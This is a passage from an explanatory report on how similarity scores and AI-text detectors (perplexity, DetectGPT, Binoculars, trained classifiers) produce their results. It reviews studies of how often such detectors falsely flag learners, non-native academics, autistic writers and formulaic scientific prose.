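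A model trained on one Java project also predicted that project better than any of the other nine. Each project has its own vocabulary and conventions, so code written independently by two colleagues will probably overlap more than code written by two strangers. A baseline for a disputed function should come from the same project if possible, or at least from the same kind of application.

Java's strict grammar doesn't seem to explain all this predictability. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu tested this in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* by removing keywords and punctuation from code, and words such as "the" and "and" from English. The gap in predictability between code and English widened, which suggests that programmers prefer familiar forms even where the grammar gives them a choice. They also found that English written by language learners, like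 the English of laws and recipes, is more predictable than general English but less predictable than Java. The learner's essay therefore needs to be compared with other learners' writing.

The number of GitHub files containing a piece of code is a poor measure of how often people write it independently, because copied files can inflate the count. Lopes, Maj and colleagues mapped duplicate files on GitHub in *DéjàVu* (2017). The full paper, reprinted in Máj's *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (2023), reports that only 85 million of the 428 million files they examined in 4.5 million projects were distinct, even though they had excluded forks, GitHub's official copies of projects. In JavaScript, 94% of files duplicated the other 6%, while in Java 40% of files were duplicates. Leaving out files with fewer than 50 tokens made little difference.

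The duplication came mainly from JavaScript developers storing downloaded libraries alongside their own code, not from convergence. Only 6% of JavaScript projects did this, but they held almost 70% of the files. A function that appears in 10,000 repositories may therefore have a single author. An investigator who counted it as 10,000 independent inventions would conclude that anybody might write it, and would clear someone who had copied it. Choosing popular projects doesn't solve the problem, since 44% of the files in the most popular JavaScript projects were duplicates. The investigator has to remove duplicates first and count independent authors instead of files.

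### A baseline for one disputed item

The chemist's editor, who has a methods paragraph with a similarity score of 60%, could build a baseline in four steps:

1. Choose the task narrowly. Paragraphs of about 150 words on the same laboratory procedure are a fair comparison, and journal articles in general are not.
2. Collect independent attempts. The editor takes one paragraph from each of many unrelated laboratories, all recent enough to follow current conventions but older than the suspected source, and removes any known copies.
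3. Compute the same score, with the same tool, database and settings. Each published paragraph is probably in the database already, so the editor must exclude its own article or it will match itself at 100%.
4. Find the percentile of the disputed paragraph, meaning the share of the independent paragraphs that score lower.

Suppose the editor collects 99 independent paragraphs and 24 of them score 60% or more. The chemist's paragraph is at about the 76th percentile. To be cautious, the editor counts her paragraph as independent too, so 25 out of 100 reach that score. The likelihood ratio for copying is therefore at most 4, even if every copied paragraph would score that high.

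If none of the 99 reached 60%, the match rate for independent work could still be as high as about 3% (3 divided by the number of attempts) at the usual 95% confidence level. The editor could safely claim a ratio of about 33. To support a ratio of 1,000, she would need about 3,000 independent paragraphs, all scoring below 60%, which is more than most narrow genres can provide.

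## How AI-text detectors turn predictable writing into a high score

An AI-text detector also depends on a baseline. The chemist's editor could build hers from 99 paragraphs on the same laboratory procedure. A detector uses a language model's predictions or a large collection of labelled texts, and either may be a poor baseline for a B1 learner's essay about buses.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts detectors into three families. Token-statistics detectors measure how predictable a text is, zero-shot detectors compare it with alternatives a model could have produced, and classifiers learn from labelled examples. All three can give the learner's essay a high score, but for different reasons.

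### Raw predictability

In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a language model's most likely tokens after "President" are "Joe" (0.37), "Biden" (0.24) and "Donald" (0.11). A token-statistics detector looks up the probability of the token the writer used.

Suppose the learner writes "The bus is cheap and comfortable," and a more fluent writer writes "The bus is cheap but draughty." The table shows made-up but plausible probabilities for each token after "The bus is". Surprise is the number of bits a token carries, so a token with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits. Rank is the token's place in the model's list of possible tokens, where 1 is the most likely.

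| Writer | Token | Probability | Surprise (bits) | Rank | Log₂ of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | cheap | 1/16 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| | and | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | comfortable | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| | full stop | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fluent writer | cheap | 1/16 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| | but | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| | draughty | 1/4,096 | 12 | 1,024 | 10 |
| | full stop | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The log-likelihood score is the average log probability per token:

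$$\text{log-likelihood} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The average log-probability is −9/4 = −2.25 for the learner and −20/4 = −5 for the fluent writer. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise, which gives 4.8 for the learner and 32 for the fluent writer. The average log-rank is 0.75 for the learner and 3.25 for the fluent writer. By all three measures the learner's sentence looks more machine-made, almost entirely because the fluent writer used "draughty", a word the learner probably doesn't know.

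The logarithm in log-rank keeps one rare word from dominating the average. Without it, the average ranks would be 2 and 258. The logarithm seems to improve detection in practice. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared scores on news articles and reported an average AUROC of 0.87 for log-rank, 0.83 for log-likelihood and 0.76 for plain rank.

A standard phrase lowers a sentence's average surprise by adding tokens that are easy to predict. After "washed three times with deionized", the word "water" is nearly certain, and in a fixed genre every sentence has tokens like this. Adding four of them to the fluent writer's sentence would spread its 20 bits over eight tokens instead of four and lower its perplexity from 32 to 5.7, even though the writer still chose "draughty".

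The case for using such scores rests on how models choose words. In *GLTR*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) assumed that text generators mostly pick the words they rank as most likely. Their tool colours each word by rank: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. The learner's four tokens would all be green, while "draughty" would be purple. Words from outside the top 100 appeared 2.41 times as often in human texts as in texts by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. But the human texts were newspaper articles, scientific abstracts and children's books, so the comparison supports a claim about professional writers and GPT-2, not about the learner.

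Early versions of GPTZero, a commercial detector, added a second measure called burstiness. Definitions vary, but Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, calculate it as the standard deviation of sentence lengths divided by their mean. Sentences of 6, 7 and 8 words give 0.12, and sentences of 2, 5 and 14 words give 0.73. A learner who keeps to one safe sentence pattern will score low on burstiness too. Za’rour and Altakhaineh (2026), in *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, list low perplexity, low burstiness, formulaic language, consistent formality and low lexical diversity as features that make second-language academic prose predictable. These features tend to have the same cause, so they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

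Raw scores also depend on the task, whoever does the writing. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives two examples. The prompt "1, 2, 3," leads to "4, 5, 6", which has very low perplexity. A request for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist leads to high-perplexity text, because those words seldom occur together. A detector that sees only the answer would tend to label the numbers machine-written and the capybara text human-written.

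### Comparing a text with its alternatives

DetectGPT deals with this by comparing the text with close variants of itself. Another language model blanks out about 15% of the words, in short stretches, and fills the gaps. After about 100 such rewrites, the detector calculates

$$d = \log p(x) - \text{average of } \log p(\tilde{x}),$$

where $x$ is the original and each $\tilde{x}$ is a rewrite. It then divides $d$ by the standard deviation of the rewrites' scores. Mitchell and colleagues hypothesised that a model's own text sits near a local peak of probability, so that most rewrites make it less probable, while rewrites of human text go either way. The capybara no longer matters much, because the rewrites are also about a capybara. On news articles, AUROC rose from 0.83 for log-likelihood to 0.97. On short stories it rose only from 0.95 to 0.97.

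The hypothesis about human text is doubtful where the wording is conventional. Replacing "draughty" with "slow" makes the fluent writer's sentence more probable. The learner already uses the common word nearly everywhere, so replacing "cheap" with "economical" or "comfortable" with "agreeable" makes her sentence less probable. The effect is even clearer with the chemist's "washed three times with deionized water", because a stock phrase is the usual way to say something and nearly every rewrite of it is less usual. Comparing a text with its rewrites therefore corrects for an odd topic but does little to correct for conventional wording, which may even count as evidence that a machine wrote the text.

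Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the rewrites with alternatives for one token at a time. The detector leaves the text as it is and asks what the model could have put at each position. The score is

$$d = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability when a sampling model draws every token afresh. If the same model draws and scores the tokens, $-\mu$ is the total entropy of its predictions. The top of the fraction is then log-likelihood plus entropy: how predictable the text is, less how predictable the model's own choices would have been. In tests on text from five models, with the detector using the model that wrote the text, entropy alone had an average AUROC of 0.50, which is guessing. Log-likelihood alone had 0.87. The combination had 0.99.

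Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, divides instead of subtracting:

$$B = \frac{\log \text{perplexity}}{\log \text{cross-perplexity}}$$

Binoculars uses two closely related language models and divides a text's log-perplexity by its log cross-perplexity. The first is the average surprise of the text's tokens under one model. The second is the average surprise expected under that model if each next token were drawn from the other model's predictions. Human text scores about 1, and Binoculars classifies anything below 0.901 as machine-written. A passage about a capybara, written by GPT-4, had a higher perplexity than the average human text but scored 0.73.

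### Where the correction runs out

Some detectors try to correct for convergence by subtracting or dividing by expected predictability. If both models give four possible tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the expected surprise is 1.75 bits. A writer who picks tokens in those proportions also averages 1.75 bits, so the ratio of actual to expected surprise is 1. If a fully forced token follows each choice, the average surprise halves, and a detector using raw perplexity would be more likely to flag the text. The expected surprise also halves, so the ratio stays at 1.

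So the correction works for tokens that nobody could have chosen differently. It also helped when Hans and colleagues tested student essays with the threshold set to flag one human essay in 10,000. Perplexity alone caught 78% of the essays by ChatGPT, and the ratio caught 98%.

It doesn't work for a writer who had several options and chose a predictable one. Suppose the learner picks the likeliest option 70% of the time, the next 20% of the time and the others 5% each. Her average surprise is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4 bits, so her ratio is 1.4/1.75 = 0.8, well inside the machine range. The effect on Fast-DetectGPT can be as strong. Bao and colleagues report scores of around 3 for machine text and 0 for human text, and a writer who took the likeliest option at each of just 11 such positions would score exactly 3.

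The detector divides a text's surprise by the surprise expected of a language model, but a fair correction for the learner would divide by the surprise expected of other B1 writers. How much this matters depends on how strongly such writers favour the most common word, and Binoculars classified over 99% of essays correctly in the one collection of learners' essays that Hans and colleagues tried.

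The correction becomes unstable when nearly every token is forced. If the expected surprise of the chemist's whole paragraph is only 20 bits and the actual surprise is 17, the ratio is 0.85 and Binoculars flags it. A colleague's paragraph differs in one word, which the model rates as eight times less probable. That adds 3 bits and raises the ratio to 1.0. In a freely written text with an expected surprise of 500 bits, the same word would change the ratio by only 0.006. For a list of primes, the actual and expected surprise are both close to zero, so their ratio is meaningless. Code also has many forced tokens, but Hans and colleagues didn't test Binoculars on it, so there is no reason to trust its result for FizzBuzz.

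*SPADE* (2026) still uses Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT for comparison, running them on newer pairs of models such as Qwen3-8B and its base version. A better model predicts text more accurately, but it still isn't predicting what B1 learners in particular would write.

### The US Constitution

In 2023, GPTZero labelled part of the US Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". According to Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023), passages from the Bible got similar results. GPTZero's creator, Edward Tian, explained that the Constitution appeared repeatedly in the training data of many models, so they had learned to produce text like it.

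Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on 11 well-known or otherwise revealing texts. These are six of them:

| Text | Log perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Ratio | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Yes |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Passage from the *Cosmos* series | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | Yes |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | No |
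| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | No |
| Unreleased Bob Dylan song | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | No |

The Constitution's perplexity is equivalent to about two equally likely options per token, compared with 15 for the Dickens chapter. Dividing by cross-perplexity removes only part of this effect. A model that has memorized a text predicts it with confidence, which lowers cross-perplexity too, but the predictions keep some spread, while the next word in the Constitution is almost always the most likely one. Memorization may not explain all three flags, because the *Cosmos* passage has fairly ordinary perplexity and still falls below the threshold.

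Detectors can misjudge the Constitution and a learner's essay for different reasons. The Constitution has low perplexity because its text is repeated in the training data. A model that had never seen it would probably find its eighteenth-century legal English hard to predict, and nobody writing independently today would produce it word for word. A learner's essay can have low perplexity even though no model has seen it, because it uses common words in common patterns. Fixing one fault could leave the other in place, so a company that shows its detector classifying the Constitution as human-written has shown little about how it classifies learners' essays.

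Hans and colleagues point out that the Constitution's score is consistent with what Binoculars measures, which is how likely a similar language model would be to generate the text. People wrote the Constitution, but a model can readily reproduce it, so it is a mistake to treat the score as evidence of who wrote it first.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

A trained classifier is a neural network that can use any difference, even an accidental one, between the human and machine texts in its training set, not just how predictable they are. If the human texts were rambling forum posts and the machine texts were tidy essays, a tidy essay by a person would get a high score.

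*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram, a company that sells such a classifier, tries to remove accidental differences between the human and AI texts it trains on. For each human text, the company had a language model write a "mirror" of similar length on the same topic, for example by asking for an essay with the same title. It trained a first version of the classifier on these pairs and ran it on about 28 million human documents. It then added human texts that the classifier had wrongly flagged to the training set, each with its own mirror, and trained again. On Wikipedia articles held back from training, this cut the false positive rate from 5.34% to 0.05%.

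This method could help the learner a great deal. The pool contained 165,000 texts by people writing English as a second language. If enough of them resemble her essay, the network learns that short sentences and words like "comfortable" don't indicate machine writing. In effect, her peers' writing becomes part of the baseline, which perplexity can't offer. But this protects her only to the extent that the pool covers writing like hers, and over half of it was reviews, while just 23,000 documents were student writing. Outsiders can seldom check the coverage of other products. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) notes that the companies' accuracy claims are hard to verify because their data and methods are proprietary.

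Mirrors also become less useful as a task allows fewer correct answers. The mirror of a list of primes, unlike that of a story, is the same text, so it appears in the training set labeled both human and AI. The best a classifier can do is assign that text a 50% chance of being AI-written, in line with the limit that total variation distance puts on every detector. Standard laboratory procedures come close to this case. In its notes on version 3.3, Pangram says the classifier is for long-form writing in complete sentences, and lists instructions, technical manuals, reference sections and templated writing among the texts more susceptible to error. The company also adjusts the scores to lean away from false positives, which makes the chemist's paragraph less likely to be flagged but doesn't show who wrote it.

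A trained classifier can still learn to use predictability if it helped to separate the training texts. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2's output. The classifier was more likely to flag a post if it had lower perplexity or was shorter. Burstiness made no detectable difference. Some products openly combine the approaches. By 2023, for example, GPTZero had a trained network that also used perplexity and burstiness.

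Park and colleagues provide the best evidence of how differently the families score the same prose. They compared 135,389 documents by non-native speakers, most of them academic, with versions that a professional editor had corrected by hand. The more the editor had changed, the more the token-statistics scores moved towards "AI", with a correlation of 0.29. Park and colleagues suggest that editing made the wording more predictable. Scores from two of the three classifiers moved towards "human" instead. In all three families, a more varied vocabulary went with slightly lower AI scores, and a larger share of function words such as "the" and "of" went with slightly higher ones. These correlations were only about 0.07, so limited vocabulary accounts for little of the change in any one document's score. The study didn't include current commercial detectors.

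On a benchmark in *MELD* (2026), GPTZero caught 96% of undisguised machine texts, Binoculars 70% and GLTR 46%, each at a false positive rate of 1%. That 1% is an average over the benchmark's human texts, so the rate for intermediate learners or chemists may differ.

### A score without a source

A detector has no source document to show, because its score comes from a model's probabilities or from millions of numbers adjusted during training. Chambers and Kelley conclude that people can cross-check a plagiarism checker's output against evidence, but not a detector's. Hans and colleagues say that their detector, Binoculars, does not explain its predictions for individual texts.

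Some tools show a little more than a score. GLTR colours words by how predictable they are, but the teacher could have guessed that "cheap" and "comfortable" would be predictable. Pangram's software can mark the passages that raised the score, but it doesn't show what about them raised it.

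## Which human writers AI-text detectors flag, and how often

A detector could plausibly flag the learner's essay as AI-written because of its low perplexity, but finding out how common such false flags are requires testing detectors on human writing. In published tests, detectors have flagged anywhere from almost none of the human texts to almost all of them.

### The TOEFL essays

An early study made the risk to language learners widely known. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The detectors flagged 61% of the essays on average. All but two essays set off at least one detector, and 18 set off all seven. The same detectors flagged about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders (mostly aged 13 or 14).

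A flag from a detector like this is weak evidence that a TOEFL essay was written by AI. Even if the detector catches every AI-written essay, it also flags 61% of human-written ones, so an AI-written essay is only about 1.6 times (1/0.61) as likely to be flagged as a human-written one. For the eighth-graders' essays, that ratio could be as high as 19.

Checking the essays with a second detector wouldn't have helped much. If the seven detectors had made their mistakes independently, they should have unanimously flagged at most about three of the 91 essays. They unanimously flagged 18, and those 18 had lower perplexity than the rest.

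To test whether vocabulary was responsible, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the eighth-graders' vocabulary, as if a non-native speaker had written the essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. Both sets of edited essays contained some of ChatGPT's wording, so a flag on one is not clearly a false positive. But ChatGPT's involvement alone can't explain why the two edits moved the scores in opposite directions, so vocabulary clearly had a large effect on these detectors' results.

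The comparison between the two groups of writers is weaker evidence. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and the American ones from an essay-scoring competition, so the two groups differed in task, topic and probably age, as well as first language. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that both samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. Schnell cautions that the findings may not apply to current systems.

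Liang and colleagues also compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, all submitted before ChatGPT came out. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English isn't the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035). This supports the proposed mechanism, though a small difference in perplexity may not be enough for a detector to flag a text.

### One collection, thirteen detectors

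The collection that Park and colleagues used in August 2026 is over a thousand times larger. It comes from Wordvice, a company that edits English texts for non-native speakers, and contains 135,389 documents. About half are academic manuscripts, and over a third are admission essays. Park and colleagues counted any flag on the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022 as a false positive, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022.

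They ran 13 freely available detectors on each document before and after editing. These are the results for ten of them:

| Detector | Family | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Log-likelihood | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI, 2019) | Classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
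| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | Classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | Zero-shot | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | Zero-shot | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Hiring an editor would therefore make MAGE less likely to flag a scientist's writing and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag it, although the author and the content stay the same. Among the 57,207 most heavily edited documents, the share MAGE flagged fell from 25% to 9% after editing. By the usual standards for effect size, editing made a practically significant difference to the scores of only seven of the 13 detectors. The paper's fuller results give different rates for a few detectors, such as 76% instead of 88% for RADAR, but the overall pattern is the same.

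The rates near 100% are largely due to the thresholds. Park and colleagues converted each detector's raw score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. For log-rank, a converted score of 0.5 corresponds to an average log-rank of 5.5, and any text below that counts as machine-written. The documents' average converted score corresponds to a log-rank of about 1.5. The fluent writer's sentence about the draughty bus, at 3.25, would also count as machine-written. Since this threshold would flag nearly all ordinary prose, the results can't be evidence about non-native writers in particular.

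The threshold for Fast-DetectGPT is also questionable, because it flags any score above 0, about the average for human text. A threshold closer to 3, the typical score for machine text, would presumably have flagged far fewer documents.

Even the 0% for Binoculars is hard to interpret. Hans and colleagues designed it to flag ratios below 0.901, but the formula that Park and colleagues give flags ratios above 1. Perhaps Park and colleagues inverted the ratio first, which would make sense of the formula. If they didn't, they looked for machine text at the wrong end of the scale, and the average document's ratio, about 0.905, was just above Binoculars' threshold.

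RoBERTa, RADAR and MAGE produce a probability, so 0.5 is the natural threshold. This makes their high rates of flagging human writing more worrying, although a careful user would still choose the threshold by testing it on similar writing.

The study included no AI-written texts, so it can't show how much machine writing the detectors would catch. A program that never flagged anything would also have a false positive rate of 0%. The study also had no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show that the detectors treat non-native writers worse. One of its three authors works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how editing affects AI scores. The results do little to serve that interest, though, since editing raised the false positive rate of several detectors.

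### Autistic writers and one author's papers

Autistic students and professors have reported being falsely accused of using AI. To test whether a detector was more likely to flag autistic people's writing, Chambers and Kelley ran OpenAI's 2019 classifier on about 60,000 Reddit posts. Some came from 13 forums about autism, where most people who post identify themselves as autistic, and the rest came from 12 general forums with similar kinds of posts. The classifier flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of those from the general forums.

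The posts from the autism forums were shorter, which could have explained the difference. Chambers and Kelley therefore kept only posts of more than 300 words and cut each one to 300. The rates were then 1.7% for the autism posts and 1.2% for the others. Predictable wording doesn't seem to explain the remaining difference, because the autism posts had, if anything, slightly higher perplexity.

Some people on the autism forums aren't autistic and some on the general forums are, so the measured difference is probably too small. The forums also covered different topics, and the detector is old. The result doesn't show how current detectors behave, but it is a reason to test them on writing by people with a confirmed diagnosis.

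An OpenAI classifier, apparently the same one in both studies, flagged 93% of the Wordvice documents and under 2% of the Reddit posts. Academic prose is more formal than Reddit posts, and the two teams may also have set up the model differently, but neither paper explains a gap this large.

Za’rour and Altakhaineh examined papers by one second-language academic whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged, looking for the five features that make such prose predictable. A simulated detector that responded to frequent features flagged 62% of the papers, and one that required at least three features to occur together flagged 38%. Only 7.8% of the papers had four or five of the features. These percentages aren't error rates of real detectors, and they can't represent second-language academics in general because the author was chosen for having been flagged.

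### Low error rates in commercial detectors

The best evidence on current detectors and non-native writers comes from university admissions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. The applicants of 2020, 2021 and 2022 wrote before ChatGPT's release or within a day of it, so practically every flag on their essays is a false positive. The table shows the range across those three years.

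| Rule for a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, "AI" only | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
| GPTZero, "AI" only, high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

The false-positive rate depends heavily on which labels count as a flag. "Mixed" means that a text contains both human and AI writing, and an admissions office that treated it as a violation would have wrongly suspected up to 12% of applicants. The rate per applicant is higher than the rate per essay because each applicant submitted five essays, any of which could be flagged. At 2.8% per essay, the chance of at least one flag in five independent essays would be about 13%, close to the 11.9% that Isley and colleagues measured.

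The researchers found no evidence that international applicants, or those who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores, were falsely flagged more often. False flags were so rare under the strict labels that the study could have missed a modest difference, but a gap like the one between 61% and 5% in the 2023 study would have been obvious. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, though Pangram's error rates were just as low. The larger limitation for the B1 learner is that applicants to a master's programme taught in English usually write much better than she does.

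Two broader tests also found few errors. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas matched each of 1,992 human passages from before 2020 with texts by four language models. In every genre, Pangram flagged fewer than 1% of the human passages and missed at most 2% of any one model's passages. The commercial detectors GPTZero and Originality.ai flagged between 0% and 2.4% of the human passages, depending on the genre. Résumés are among the most formulaic texts, yet Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 192 tested. This suggests that a conventional format need not cause false flags if the details vary from person to person.

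Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions of the same three products available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 well-known writers. The passages were about 500 words each, and all were published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Fiction gives writers more freedom than most genres, so predictable writing is not the only cause of false positives.

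Even with no flags among 495 independent passages, the true flag rate could be as high as 0.6%. But Epoch AI took five passages from each writer. If one writer's passages tend to get the same result, there are only 99 independent tests, and the limit rises to 3%.

Epoch AI also measured how much AI writing the detectors missed. With a simple prompt, they missed at most two of 297 AI passages. When the model had five samples of a writer's work to imitate, they missed between 10% and 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest genre, with 24% to 29% missed, perhaps because its conventions leave fewer differences for a detector to find. The errors here were mostly missed AI text, with only one false flag among 165 human passages.

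Luckhurst (2026), in Times Higher Education, describes a study that ran 81 essays through Turnitin's AI detector. Some were entirely human-written, some entirely AI-written and some a mixture. Turnitin flagged none of the entirely human essays, but it did poorly at estimating how much of a mixed essay was AI-written. With so few essays, the study can't rule out a false positive rate of several per cent.

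### Detectors trained on test-takers' essays

ETS, which runs TOEFL and the GRE, a graduate admissions test, has checked AI detectors for bias. Yang Jiang, a research scientist there, and colleagues trained detectors on 10,000 essays by GRE candidates and 10,000 by ChatGPT, all answering the same 50 questions. *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) reports that the best detector was nearly 100% accurate on essays held back from training and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

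The detector used perplexity under GPT-2, among other features, much like the detectors that failed on TOEFL essays in 2023. But it was also trained on thousands of essays by people taking the same test, so its baseline for human writing included their predictable prose.

Zu and colleagues trained their own detectors on essays by people taking an English proficiency test, a population closer to learners. The candidates had ten minutes to write an opinion of at least 100 words, and they worked in test centres, so there is little doubt that they wrote the essays themselves. Eight detectors were each tested on 1,000 human essays that weren't in their training data, and they wrongly flagged between 1 and 41 of them.

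If 10% of the essays in a class are AI-written, an essay flagged by the worst detector has a 73% chance of being AI-written. That detector caught 97% of AI essays and was about 24 times as likely to flag an AI essay as a human one. The best detector caught 99% and was 993 times as likely to flag an AI essay, which raises the chance to 99%. However, its one false flag in 1,000 human essays is also compatible with a true false-flag rate of nearly 0.5%, which would lower the chance to 96%. These figures apply only if the AI essays come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models in the test.

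The same experiment shows that a detector with a low false positive rate can still miss many AI-written essays. One detector trained on GPT-3.5's essays flagged only 22 of the 1,000 human essays but missed 522 of 1,000 by GPT-4.

Most classrooms can't reproduce the conditions at ETS. Hao (2026) explains in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that a standardised test has fixed questions, a time limit and a large supply of genuine answers, which make detectors easier to develop and check. Hao warns that classifiers trained this way may be much less accurate on new questions or genres. ETS's work shows that a detector can be fair to non-native writers when it is trained on writing by people like them, but not that a product a teacher buys will be.

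### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of detector. The high rates come mostly from detectors from 2023 or earlier and from open detectors that Park and colleagues ran without adjusting their thresholds. The low rates come from recent commercial products and from detectors that ETS trained for a particular test. Progress since 2023 probably explains part of the difference, but nobody has published a test of Pangram or GPTZero on the 91 TOEFL essays alongside the original seven detectors, under the same rules. Even that test could mislead, because the essays have been public for years and a company could have trained its detector on them.

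The favourable results also depend on thresholds. For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated the human and AI passages in their own collection. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and almost 1 for novels. A teacher has no labelled collection for setting a threshold this way, so the published rates for each genre are closer to a best case than to everyday use. Pangram also did well on medium-length and long passages when Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds independently of the data, which makes its results more convincing.

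Detectors tend to make more errors on shorter texts. GPTZero flagged 2.4% of Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words, but at most 1% of news articles, blogs, novels and résumés. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin reported that its detector flagged non-native writers significantly more often than native ones only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. A B1 homework essay can be that short. Zu and colleagues achieved low error rates on essays of similar length, but with detectors trained on exactly that kind of essay.

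The evidence on subject and genre is less consistent. *Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026) tested 13 commercial and open detectors on over 280,000 samples of student coursework, theses and engineering code. The detectors performed acceptably on theses but failed systematically on short coursework and code. The study also reports substantial bias against science and engineering, which it attributes to formulaic technical writing. A failure on coursework or code can be either a false flag or a missed AI text, so this finding alone doesn't show how often the detectors flagged honest students.

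Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found the opposite pattern in published abstracts. Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts and 2% of chemistry abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 15% and 1%. But these abstracts may contain real AI writing. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, including 74 in theology. If theology's style were enough to cause a flag, some of these older abstracts should have been flagged too, unless that style has changed a lot in ten years. The simplest explanation is that many of the recent theologians had help from AI. The result would then not conflict with the student study, because the difference between theology and chemistry would reflect AI use rather than detector errors.

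Karr and colleagues also had a language model improve the prose of the older abstracts. Pangram then flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%, though the ideas and much of the content came from the human authors. For a second-language writer, this may be a bigger practical risk than a false flag on unaided prose. If the learner writes her essay about buses herself and asks a chatbot to improve the English, a detector may correctly recognise the chatbot's wording, and her teacher may wrongly conclude that she didn't write the essay.

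### Writers who remain untested

The learner belongs to one of the groups with the least evidence. No study described here measures how often Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin flags ordinary homework by intermediate learners. The master's applicants were more advanced, the ETS detectors aren't the ones teachers use, and the TOEFL study is more than three years old. Younger learners and beginners have an even smaller range of words and constructions, so results for university applicants may not apply to them.

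Karr and colleagues tested abstracts, where authors describe their own findings, and Epoch AI tested scientific passages from papers by well-known scientists. Neither study reports results for methods sections separately, so a chemist can learn little from them about how often detectors flag those sections. A detector could have a false positive rate of zero on general samples of scientific prose and still flag many paragraphs about washing steps.

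Reports of false accusations also differ by race. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. The survey doesn't show whether detectors, teachers or both were responsible. Testing detectors on essays by students from each group would help settle that.

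Another limitation is that nearly all the low false positive rates come from writing that predates ChatGPT, which researchers use because they can be confident that people wrote it. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have read chatbots' prose, and many learners study English with a chatbot. If they pick up its phrases, their unaided writing may resemble AI output more closely than essays from 2020 do. To measure this, researchers would need new essays written under supervision, like those ETS collects at its test centres, because some essays collected online will be AI-written. To show with 95% confidence that a detector flags no more than one in 1,000 B1 learners, they would need about 3,000 such essays, each by a different learner, with none flagged.

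## Reading a plagiarism score in a constrained genre

A text-matching tool shows a teacher the matching passages, but she still has to judge whether people writing independently would have used the same wording. She can't tell that from the percentage at the top of the report.

### How Moss finds a match

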